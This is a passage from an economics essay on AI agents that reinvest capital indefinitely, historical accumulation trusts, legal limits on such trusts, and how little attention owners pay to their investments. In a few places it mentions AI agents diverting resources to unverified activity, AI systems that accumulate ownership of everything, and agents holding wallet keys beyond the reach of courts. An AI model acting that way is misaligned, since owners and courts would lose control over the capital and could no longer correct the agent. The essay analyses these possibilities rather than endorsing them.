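The equations are the same whether the interest goes to a retired saver, a trust or a wallet with no owner, so they do not show who benefits. The model also starts with an economy that is already expanding in fixed proportions, so it gives no reason to think that a real economy would reach that state.

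It also assumes that the ore never gets harder to mine. The economist David Ricardo described this condition for land in 1814, when he wrote to Thomas Malthus that profits would never fall if every addition to capital came with a new piece of fertile land. In the example, growth stops once poorer ore reduces each robot's output from 12.1 tonnes to 10.

### Who pays for the next machine

Even if machines can build machines, someone has to be willing to pay for them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no wages to spend, so demand falls to 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

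In Imas's numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners only 20 cents, so total output falls by nearly 48%. This calculation leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, investment must rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at its old level. That seems unrealistic to Imas unless many more profitable projects appear.

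Those projects could be machines that build more machines. Von Neumann's economy invests its whole surplus and never runs short of demand, whereas the island's economy shrinks because its owners invest only to sell fish and coconuts. Agents with a standing instruction to grow their capital would keep ordering machines as long as the machines were profitable. Automatic reinvestment therefore makes a collapse in demand less likely, but it also makes it easier for an economy to grow while most people get nothing from the growth.

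Imas thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely because it would require almost complete automation, owners who never want anything new, and governments that do nothing about it.

Some people might want endless production. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, points to goods whose value depends on having more of them than a rival. If the larger army nearly always wins, a country gains from another thousand drones however many already exist. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would also never have enough capital. Once machines can build machines unaided, one such person could in principle drive capital's share of income towards 100%. Alexander could not think of a reason for a rich person to finance a closed loop, and these examples provide some. But such a loop would still serve a human wish,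 so it belongs to the future in which patient people own everything.

Part of the money for automation now comes from the savings of workers, whose wages automation may reduce. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can be funded without those savings. They use the term "artificial labour" for AI systems and robots that do human work. "Automation breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of artificial labour and ordinary capital cover all the investment that further automation needs.

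Edhan and Hellman show that automation can help to finance itself even when it makes the economy less productive. Suppose an economy produces 100, and the owners of capital and AI receive 50 of it and save 40%, or 20. If further automation costs 25, workers have to supply the other 5. If some badly chosen automation then lowers output to 98 but raises the owners' income to 65, the owners save 26, which covers the 25 without any money from workers.

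If owners save too little, the opposite can happen. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they saved. Longer-lasting software then makes many programmers unnecessary. In a simulation where people save little, wages eventually fall by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

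In Edhan and Hellman's model, investment no longer depends on workers after breakaway. It still depends on the savings of the people who own the machines, and they could decide to spend more.

### Why returns used to fall

Capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital reduces capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if adding capital raises it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate complements with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Water is scarce, so they earn a lot by selling it. If they all keep digging new oases, water becomes so cheap that their total earnings fall, and everyone else gains.

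Trammell and Patel's essay responds to Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages rose, which corrected the inequality that accumulation had caused.

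There is strong evidence that a shortage of workers still limits growth through reinvestment. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Countries with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. And if machines could already multiply without being limited by a shortage of workers, each new technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

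Full automation would end the correction, because once machines can do every job or offer a close substitute for the human version, adding machines no longer requires adding workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital and labour to become gross substitutes at that point, but they make no claim about when it will come.

The table shows this difference using a standard production function. Capital starts with a third of all income and earns 20% a year before depreciation, the value that machines lose as they age. Technology and the number of workers stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes, and the table uses 0.5 and 2.

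| Capital per worker (start = 1) | Return, complements | Capital's share, complements | Return, substitutes | Capital's share, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 5% | 10.9% | 61% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 83% |

With substitutes, the return never falls below about 6.7%, however much capital there is.

### How high returns have to stay

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100%. People stop adding to their capital once its return no longer covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. Unless labour becomes completely worthless, capital's share approaches 100% only if returns stay above this level forever. Otherwise the share might stop rising at 60% or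 70%.

An agent that reinvests everything requires no reward for waiting, so it keeps adding capital at lower returns than savers would accept. In the table's two economies, capital depreciates by 6% a year. Savers who require 4% for waiting stop adding capital when the return falls to 10%, while the agents continue until it falls to 6%.

| | Savers who want 4% for waiting | Agents that reinvest everything |
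|---|---|---|
| Complements | Capital stops at 1.6 times its starting level | Capital stops at 2.2 times its starting level |
| Substitutes | Capital stops at 16 times its starting level, with 67% of income | Capital never stops growing, and its share approaches 100% |

As long as capital and labour are complements, an instruction to reinvest makes little difference because the economy soon runs short of workers. Once they are substitutes, that instruction can determine whether capital's share stops at two-thirds or keeps rising. Even then, growth in this example eventually slows to less than 1% a year.

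Faster depreciation could stop agents from accumulating capital too. Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. The newest AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value in a year, which would raise the hurdle to about 33% for people and 30% for agents. Trammell and Patel cite the same depreciation rate for AI chips, but they expect interest rates in a fully automated world to be many times higher than 5%. Nobody has data from such an economy to settle the question.

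The speed of automation matters as well. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy in which machines eventually take over every task. Workers can still keep a stable share of income, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. Labour's share changes each year by

(1 − σ) × wage growth − θ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and θ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. If σ is 0.5 and wages grow 2% a year, labour's share is stable when θ is 1%. If θ were 3% and wages grew no faster, labour's share would halve in about 35 years. In a September 2024 draft, Bond and Kremens estimated that automation in the United States was too slow to push labour's share towards zero. AI has changed so much since then that the estimate needs redoing, but the formula still applies.

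People may also go on paying for things that only other people can provide, such as live concerts. Trammell gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. With L fixed at 1, human services receive 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, and another concert is worth far more to them than another appliance.

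Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, because land, historical artefacts and other things that stay scarce will compete with human services for people's money. Human services such as concerts also take time, which people may prefer to spend on better entertainment from machines. Even if Trammell is wrong, machines could still copy themselves rapidly, because a shortage of human services would limit what people consume but not how fast capital grows.

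### Who would inherit the capital

If returns hold, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to go to those who start out richest, save most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends and commit to continuing to save and invest this way. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

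In practice, it would probably go higher. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Founders of new companies currently take some wealth from older fortunes, but this would stop if the founders were AI systems that existing investors owned.

Heirs who overspend would then be the main remaining threat to a fortune. In a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealthy people to look harder for ways to limit their descendants' spending. Family trusts already do this to some extent, and AI agents might do it better, because it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one.

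Someone who binds an agent to save forever directs the capital once, and after that person dies, perhaps nobody can redirect it. The heirs may appear in the records as rich and very patient people, although they never chose to save the money and have no right to withdraw it.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds several of the unstated premises implausible, above all that people will go on owning and directing the capital. He argues that AI systems will find it very difficult to do business if the law does not let them own property, and that if it does, those instructed to accumulate should earn the best returns and end up with everything. He also doubts that anyone would respect human property claims over whole galaxies.

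A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay attributes to Beren Millidge the more specific argument that rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and that people will know too little about them to buy a share in time. Even a family that saved perfectly could fall behind because it owned the wrong assets.

Trammell and Patel explore what Piketty's theory implies for an automated economy, and they assume human ownership. They do argue that people could keep control of the state after their labour has lost its value, partly because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. Their example is biological weapons, but the commenter replies that these threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines.

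Few models consider that people might lose the capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side, provided that the AI respects human property. The model separates human from AI ownership but doesn't cover people who legally own capital and have no say over it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its equation for capital growth subtracts human consumption, depreciation and the resources that agents divert to unverified activity from output. Suppose output is 100, people consume 60 and depreciation is 20. If agents divert 5, capital grows by 15, but if they divert 25, it shrinks by 5. In this model, losing control of agents leads to a crash rather than endless compounding. The economy can seem to be booming while hidden faults build up, until something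 unexpected makes many agents fail at once.

### Taxes and minimum spending rules

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that people would respond by saving less. Firms would then have fewer machines, and workers who still had jobs would earn less. International agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it would not make them save. This objection is weaker for agents instructed to reinvest everything, because they would reinvest whatever the tax left them. Their capital would grow more slowly, but it would not stop growing at the point where human savers no longer find saving worthwhile.

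The economist Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption because he thinks inequality in what people consume matters more than inequality in what they own. In a note of 3 January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would be efficient in a simple economy that runs on capital alone. But if large investors earn higher returns, ownership would still eventually become completely concentrated. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems don't consume in the ordinary sense, so such taxes fall on people and not on AI-owned capital.

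A minimum spending rule would limit accumulation directly. The law could require everyone to spend at least a certain share of their wealth each year, or it could cap what they leave to their heirs so that they have to run down their wealth over a lifetime. Trammell and Patel assume that the state would confiscate any income that people were required to spend but didn't. They call the rule "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar", but think it has the advantages of being simple and not looking like a tax. They also consider a maximum spending rate, so that people who can no longer earn a living do not use up the capital they depend on.

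If a spending minimum is set as a share of assets, it has to rise with returns. US foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but if capital earned 30%, an owner under the same rule could still increase it by about 25% a year and double it roughly every three years. A rule based on income would avoid this problem. If people had to spend at least half of their income, nobody could reinvest more than half, whatever the return.

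Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could define spending well enough for the rule to work, and expects it to cause enormous waste as rich owners consume things just to comply. Trammell and Patel concede that some people would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research.

If the rule applied to payouts, agents would make it even easier to avoid. An agent could pay half of its income to its owner, whose second agent could invest the money the same day. The rule would therefore have to cover everything a person owns and count only what that person consumes. It still wouldn't work for a wallet that has no owner, because nobody could be ordered to spend the money.

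## What happened to funds set up to accumulate

The trustees of an accumulation trust must add its income to its capital for a long period before they pay anyone. The founder chooses once between spending and saving, and nobody chooses again until the period ends. Such trusts are the closest historical test of capital reinvested on a standing instruction. The best-known ones fell short of their founders' plans because they grew too slowly or a court stopped them.

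### Benjamin Franklin's gifts to two cities

When Franklin died in April 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each. Each city had to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship there. Borrowers repaid a tenth of the loan each year, and the city lent the repayments and interest to new applicants.

*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) quotes Franklin's forecast that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave £31,000 to grow for another century, to about £4.06 million.

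The table's Boston figures come from Vierling, and its Philadelphia figures come from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* The 1990 values come from Butterfield's *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (1990). Each fund paid out about three-quarters of its money between its two periods.

| Fund and period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1791–1891 | $4,867 | $383,000 | 4.5% |
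| Boston, 1894–1990 | $102,000 | $4.5 million | 4.0% |
| Philadelphia, 1791–1907 | $4,867 | $172,000 | 3.1% |
| Philadelphia, 1907–1990 | $39,000 | $2.0 million | 4.8% |

In the first century, Boston's fund earned half a percentage point a year less than the 5% Franklin had forecast, which left it 40% short. By the end, the two funds held a total of $6.5 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts Franklin's forecast at $36 million.

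A historian told Butterfield that Boston had more money because it invested more wisely. The growth rates suggest this was true only in the early years. After 1907, Philadelphia's money grew faster than Boston's, but from a much smaller sum.

Yenawine found that both cities failed to keep the money lent out. Apprenticeships were disappearing, and by 1923 Vierling could find practically no borrowers of the kind Franklin had in mind. Boston had instead put its fund into insurance policies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* also lists incompetence, defaults, incomplete records and graft among the causes.

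Better management would not have made either fund powerful. US output in current dollars grew by roughly 5% a year over the same two centuries, so a fund that met Franklin's target would only have kept its share of the economy. More generally, the economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* that a trust can become enormous in dollars but remain small relative to the economy, because its return may not exceed economic growth.

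When the 200 years ended, people took the money back without trouble but argued over how to spend it. One plan in Philadelphia was a concert starring Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a committee recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade, which was close to what Benjamin Franklin had wanted.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left more than £600,000, along with land that brought in about £5,000 a year. His trustees had to accumulate the income until the last of his nine living sons and grandsons had died. The eldest male descendants of his three sons would then divide the fortune.

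According to The Times' *Winged Riches*, people calculated that the fund would reach at least £19 million and perhaps £32 million. The courts upheld the will even though, according to *The Rule Against Accumulation*, it might be 80 years before anyone enjoyed the money. Parliament left the will alone but passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to prevent others like it. Under the Act, a founder could direct trustees to accumulate income only for certain periods, such as the founder's life or the 21 years after their death.

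The last of the nine died in February 1856. The Times reported that Thellusson's estate was "not much larger than when he left it". One lawsuit over how to run the trust had lasted 60 years, and there had been others. The Yorkshire estates had decayed under the supervision of the Court of Chancery. The newspaper despised Thellusson and may have exaggerated the failure, but even if the estate had doubled, it would have grown by only about 1.2% a year.

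The forecasts were also too high because they assumed 80 years of growth, while the nine lives lasted less than 59. Turning £600,000 into £19 million over 80 years takes growth of about 4.4% a year, and reaching £32 million takes about 5.1%. Over the actual period, 5% growth would have produced about £10.5 million. Legal costs and neglect explain most of the remaining gap.

Parliament acted within three years of Thellusson's death, when the fund had hardly begun to grow. It was responding to a forecast that proved wrong by a factor of at least ten.

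### Jonathan Holdeen's trusts

Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted governments to live on investment income instead of taxes. He signed 186 trust agreements, according to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). The 50 or so in that case were to last for 500 or 1,000 years, after which everything would go to the state of Pennsylvania.

Holdeen put $2.8 million into charitable trusts and calculated that they would hold quadrillions of dollars or more after a few centuries, according to a 1996 Philadelphia Inquirer account quoted in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund*. In 1961 the New York Times warned that one of the thousand-year trusts could eventually "shatter the nation's financial structure".

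The terms of the trusts made that less likely. One trust from 1945 was to pay the Unitarian church 1/500 of its income in the first year, 2/500 in the second and so on, up to all of it in the 500th. The reinvestment rate would therefore fall steadily from almost 100% to zero. At a constant 5% return, full reinvestment for 500 years would multiply the capital about 39 billion times, but with the rising payments to the church it would multiply about 210,000 times.

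Holdeen came closest of the three founders to the growth he needed. *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's opinion, cites an estimate of more than $12 million for the five trusts in dispute. If the $2.8 million went into those trusts in about 1950, it grew by roughly 5% a year. The Inquirer reports more than $20 million, which would mean faster growth if the trusts had reached that amount when the courts intervened.

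The tax authorities challenged the trusts first, and by March 1970 the Tax Court had 92 related cases pending. In 1971, the Unitarian church sued for all of the income. It had accepted its small share while Holdeen was alive, but he had died in 1967. The church argued that the trusts would eventually hold all the world's money and give Holdeen's descendants, who ran them, unimaginable power.

A judge ruled for the church in 1977, and the state's Supreme Court agreed two years later that the instructions to accumulate had been void from the start. Holdeen had foreseen this, and his deeds gave the church any income that the trusts could not lawfully accumulate, so the church began to receive about $1 million a year. UU World reports that some of Holdeen's money now pays for a programme in India that works with Dalits and landless labourers.

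The Tax Court also held that the accumulation was void, so all the income of the church's trusts belonged to the church and nothing remained to tax.

### How long institutions last

Franklin, Thellusson and Holdeen are famous partly because their plans were odd, and three founders are too few to estimate a failure rate. The essayist Gwern looks instead at the much larger group of charities founded to last forever.

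The Islamic world had many thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments that legally had to be permanent. Few survive, and even fewer grew. Gwern knows of no surviving endowment from Greco-Roman temples and hospitals. Large endowments were at greater risk because their wealth made them targets. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown took its monasteries' land, and Japanese warlords destroyed Buddhist monasteries that had grown rich enough to fight wars.

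Gwern concludes that institutions fail too often for compounding to work. Suppose a fund earns 6% a year and has a 3% chance each year of losing everything. Its expected value still grows by about 2.8% a year (1.06 × 0.97 ≈ 1.028), but its chance of surviving a century is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). If 100 people each start such a fund with $1 million, after a century about 95 of the funds will have nothing and the other five will hold about $339 million each.

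The table repeats the calculation for other risks, always with a 6% return.

| Chance of total loss each year | Funds that survive a century | Average capital after a century, counting failures (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 339 |
| 1% | 37% | 124 |
| 3% | 5% | 16 |
| 4.5% | 1% | 3.4 |
| 6% | 0.2% | 0.7 |

Gwern cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which corresponds to the 4.5% row. At that risk, the average fund still more than triples. With 6% returns, the average fund shrinks only if the yearly risk exceeds about 5.7%. Gwern thinks returns are lower than 6%, because historical averages tend to leave out markets that revolutions and wars wiped out. Including those markets, Gwern puts the 20th-century return after inflation closer to 2%. At that rate, a 2% yearly risk cancels the average fund's growth.

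Gwern also mentions the estate of Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron. It lost about three-quarters of its real value over nearly a century in which the US economy boomed, although it paid out little and suffered no confiscation. One commenter on The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) thought the trustees had robbed the heirs, while another suspected that much of the money had been tied up in a declining family business.

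Trammell objects to the inference from waqfs because their failures were not independent. If a conqueror has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year and seizes every waqf in the region, the chance that a waqf lasts a thousand years is about 0.7%. That chance is the same whether the region has one waqf or a billion, so finding no survivors among thousands is much weaker evidence than it seems. Gwern replies that a billion failures would still tell us something about how durable waqfs are.

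Trammell is right about the statistics, and the point also applies to AI agents. A thousand funds could all fail on the same day if their agents run on the same model and keep the funds' money with the same broker.

Uncertainty about the annual risk of failure also raises a fund's estimated chance of survival. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%, the chance of lasting a century is about 30%, because a fund that faces the lower risk will probably survive. If the risk were known to be 3%, the average of the two, the chance would be only about 5%. Gwern's evidence makes it unlikely that any particular fund will last, but it can't rule out a few very large survivors.

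An institution can also outlive its founder's purpose. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that people would pray for his soul. He paid for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. A fellow of the college, quoted in a comment on Hanson's blog, says it has one chaplain and no clerks, and prays for Wykeham twice a year. The fellows have chosen their own successors for more than 600 years, and in that time they redirected the money to purposes they cared about more.

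### Legal limits on accumulation

The rule against perpetuities, the oldest legal limit on long-lived funds, restricts how long a founder can keep ownership unsettled. In its classic form, it cancels a gift in a will or trust unless the recipient's right to it is certain to be settled, if ever, within 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson's will complied because it tied the waiting period to nine living people. The Accumulations Act added a separate limit on how long trustees could hold back income.

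Charities have more freedom to accumulate income. New York law lets a charitable trust do so for any length of time under a court's supervision. Pennsylvania's courts ask whether the period is reasonable for the trust's purpose. Before the Holdeen case, they had rejected a 400-year accumulation as unnecessary and "charitably purposeless". The IRS, the US tax authority, also denies tax exemption to an organisation that exists only to accumulate income for 20 years before giving it away.

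Several jurisdictions have since relaxed these limits. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) traces the change in the United States to a 1986 federal tax on gifts that skip a generation. The tax came with an exemption, and a family could extend its benefit by leaving the money in a trust for as long as the law allowed. Bankers and estate planners began to promote trusts that last 1,000 years or forever, and many of these trusts are now in states such as South Dakota and Delaware. In 2009, England abolished its limit on accumulation for most new private trusts but kept a 21-year limit for charities.

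In *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, Sitkoff (2005) put the American perpetual trust industry at $100 billion. Sitkoff pointed out that states had raced to abolish the rule against perpetuities while giving little attention to the separate limits on accumulation, which could still apply to these trusts. But a perpetual trust doesn't have to accumulate, and many let the trustees pay the family whatever it needs.

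The Tax Reform Act of 1969 introduced a minimum annual payout for private foundations in the United States, now about 5% of investment assets. At a 6% return, a foundation that pays out the minimum grows by about 1% a year. Over a century, its assets multiply by 2.7, compared with 339 if it paid out nothing.

The payout rule overrode founders who had wanted their funds to accumulate. J. B. Finley, who died in 1919, ordered his estate's trustee to save a quarter of its income until the capital reached $3 million. Rahauser recounts in a court opinion that the bank in charge asked for permission to change the terms after the 1969 Act. University endowments generally escape the payout rule because tax law does not treat them as private foundations.

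### Should the law enforce bargains with the dead?

Hanson thinks these limits do harm. Overcoming Bias' *Ancestor Worship is Efficient* argues that many people would gladly set up trusts to grow long after their deaths and then pay distant descendants to remember their names or pray to their gods. Both sides would gain from such deals, but he says courts block them because people hate being controlled by the dead and want the resources of the dead. If courts enforced the deals, the trusts would come to dominate the economy and push interest rates down, as he also predicted in *Dreamtime Finance*.

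To show how much is at stake, Hanson notes that nearly risk-free interest rates stayed above 9% a year from 3000 BC to AD 1350. A dollar compounding at 9% over that period would have grown by a factor of more than 10¹⁶². The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no fund could have earned this return for long. Lenders earned 9% on modest sums, but a fund large enough to matter would have run out of borrowers who could pay that rate. The early rates are therefore weak evidence of how much founders lost when courts refused to enforce such deals.

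In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, Lam (2019) argues that the powerful institutions that enforce a person's rights over wealth after death are morally illegitimate. Almost nobody thinks the dead should vote, so defenders of perpetual trusts need a reason why rights over wealth survive death when political rights do not, and Lam finds no principled one.

Hanson's bargain also affects people who never agreed to it. Distant descendants gain when the trust pays out. Until then, people live in an economy where trusts own more and more, though patient saving also gives these people more machines to work with and cheaper loans. Whether they gain overall depends on whether the trust's capital raises wages, as capital did in the past, or replaces workers, as it might under full automation.

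### What an AI manager would change

An AI agent could prevent some of these failures. It can keep complete records, collect loans on time and work for far less than a board of trustees. Suppose a fund earns 6% a year before costs, and an agent cuts those costs from 1.5% of the capital a year to 0.2%. After a century, the fund would be about 3.4 times as large as it would have been with the higher costs. Cutting the yearly risk of total loss from 3% to 1% matters more, because it makes the fund nearly eight times as likely to survive the century. But much of that risk comes from wars, governments and lawsuits that a better manager cannot prevent.

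As Christiano suggested, an agent might also stay loyal to a purpose for longer than human trustees do. But models go out of date quickly, and someone has to choose each replacement. Over 200 years, those choices could change a fund's purpose as much as the election of new fellows did, unless each agent faithfully chooses its own successor.

Courts would keep their power over most of the money that agents manage. Holdeen's trustees deposited $7 million with a trust company in Philadelphia, where the local courts could control it. A court can likewise order a broker or bank to hand over or freeze an agent's funds, whether or not the agent agrees. An agent with the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet can ignore a court order, but then it also loses the protection of the law. In 1904 a Massachusetts court found that Boston's aldermen had no right to manage Franklin's fund and appointed new trustees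 to keep it going, which no court could do for a wallet whose key was lost.

Courts also act only when somebody asks them to. Holdeen's first trust for the Unitarians accumulated income for 26 years before the church sued, and it sued because it stood to receive the money. According to Roberts, the delay occurred because no interested party had brought the matter to court. If a fund names no beneficiary until the distant future, the tax authorities may be the only ones with a reason to complain.

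Most agent-managed capital today falls outside these limits. The rules on perpetuities and accumulation apply to trusts and wills, and the 5% rule applies to foundations. A living person can leave a brokerage account untouched for decades, and a company can exist forever, although tax law discourages companies from hoarding profits. Agents that trade in customers' accounts or run small companies can therefore lawfully keep reinvesting until an owner stops them.

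## How much attention owners pay to their investments

Owners can stop an agent from reinvesting only if they notice what it is doing. The argument's third premise is that they will notice less and less, because their attention won't keep pace with their capital. People have long handed their savings to fund managers and pension plans, and data on these investors only partly support the premise.

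### When a check is worth the time

Checking an account takes time. Under the theory of rational inattention, owners should check only when they expect to gain more than that time is worth, so an owner can sensibly ignore an account for a year.

Suppose a check takes an hour, which the owner values at $50. Something goes wrong with the manager's work about once every ten years, and it then costs the owner 10% of the capital a year until the next check. If the owner checks every T years, a problem lasts T/2 years on average before the owner finds it, so

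yearly cost = c/T + pdWT/2

where c is the cost of a check, p is the number of problems per year, d is the share of capital lost each year while a problem lasts, and W is the capital. Rarer checks reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / pdW)

For the online shop with $10,000, the best interval is exactly a year. The table shows how the interval changes with the amount of capital and the manager's reliability.

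| Capital | A problem every 10 years | A problem every 40 years | A problem every 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| $100,000 | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| $1,000,000 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year |

An owner with a hundred times as much capital should check it only ten times as often. Even if the owner calculates perfectly, the number of checks should therefore grow more slowly than the capital. If capital grows 8% a year, the best number of checks grows about 4% a year. This lag does no harm here, because the combined cost of checks and undetected problems falls from 1% of the capital a year at $10,000 to 0.1% at $1 million.

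The result changes if more capital takes longer to check. If ten shops take ten hours to check, the best interval stays at a year and the hours of checking grow in proportion to the capital. An owner with $100 million in such shops would need 10,000 hours of checking a year, more than there are in a year, and would have to hire people.

Owners have less reason to check a more reliable manager, so problems last longer when they occur. The owner of $10,000 whose manager fails once in 1,000 years should check once a decade, so a problem lasts five years on average, compared with six months under yearly checks. Owners also have to guess how reliable the manager is, and a record without problems is weak evidence. A manager who causes a problem every ten years on average still has a 37% chance of getting through any given decade without one.

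Owners also check their investments when they need money to spend. *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market with Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (2013) models a consumer who pays one cost to observe a portfolio and another to move money out of it. If the fixed part of the transfer cost is small enough, the consumer eventually checks at regular intervals, each time withdrawing enough to live on until the next check. If it is large, the timing continues to depend on the consumer's finances. An owner who lives on a salary while an agent reinvests everything doesn't need to check the portfolio for spending money.

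### How often people look

Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Attention*, measured attention by counting logins. They had records for 1.17 million American retirement accounts at the fund manager Vanguard in 2007 and 2008, and focused on 100,000 whose owners received no quarterly statements by post. The median owner logged in on 36 days in two years, about once every three weeks, and traded on one day. Some 4.2% logged in on more than half of all trading days, and 2.7% never logged in.

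That is more attention than is optimal in the simple model. The median balance was about $60,000. If a problem occurs every ten years and a login takes only five minutes, the model's best interval between logins for that balance is about six weeks.

Many of these logins had little to do with managing money. Sicherman and colleagues compare them to "shaking the piggy bank". If the market had risen during the week, more people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday, although prices could not have changed between the two visits. Login counts therefore probably overstate how much owners supervise their investments.

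Owners logged in more often when their balances were larger. The increase was strong up to around $500,000 and weaker from there to around $1.5 million. Above that, the sample had too few accounts to show a clear trend. Individual owners also logged in more often as their own balances grew, so the pattern isn't only due to attentive people being richer.

This is evidence against the idea that owners stop looking at their investments as they get richer, but logins cannot grow in proportion to capital for long. If the median owner's balance grew a hundredfold, a proportional increase in logins would require logging in on 3,600 days in a 731-day period. A richer owner could spend longer on each visit, which login counts do not measure.

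Owners also choose when to check their investments. On the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index of American shares, 9.5% fewer owners logged in, which Sicherman and colleagues call the ostrich effect. Logins also fell by about 4% when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, rose by ten points. They rose by about 4% for each extra front-page story about the stock market.

The effect reversed after one-day falls of more than about 3%, when logins were higher than after a flat day. Falls that large were rare outside the 2008 crash. Among owners whose logins clearly depended on the previous day's market, 79% logged in less after a fall and 21% logged in more. Among owners who held no shares, about two-thirds of those with a clear pattern logged in more after a fall. One explanation is that a rising market felt like bad news to people who had missed it.

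The habit extends beyond retirement savings. *The Ostrich in Us* tracks logins to personal bank accounts and finds that people look more when they hold more cash, when they have less consumer debt, and when their balance goes from negative to positive. *Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) finds that brokerage customers pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares. This also affects their trading, because they have to log in to trade.

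Real investors often look less when they have more reason to expect trouble, which is the opposite of what owners do in the simple model. An agent that slowly loses money could therefore go unexamined for longer than one that does well. The argument about compounding concerns agents that do well, whose owners probably look often because the news is good. But those owners may look only at the balance and learn nothing about how the agent produced it.

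The Vanguard records are limited evidence about agents because they date from before most people had a brokerage app on their phone, and because most of the money was in funds that needed little supervision.

### What happens when owners do nothing

People can look at an account regularly and never change its settings. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied this in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), using records from a large American company. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up for the company's retirement plan. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, which they could change or cancel at any time.

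Participation was 86% among employees hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it. About three in five of the new participants kept both the 3% rate and the default fund, a combination hardly any earlier employee had chosen. Some took the default as advice from the company, while others never got round to changing it.

The same inertia would tend to keep an agent on its default setting, whether that is to reinvest its income or to send half of it to the owner's bank account. Whoever chooses the default therefore largely decides how much of the capital accumulates. Changing it for every new customer could affect accumulation more than persuading owners one at a time to pay attention.

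### Growing richer without selling

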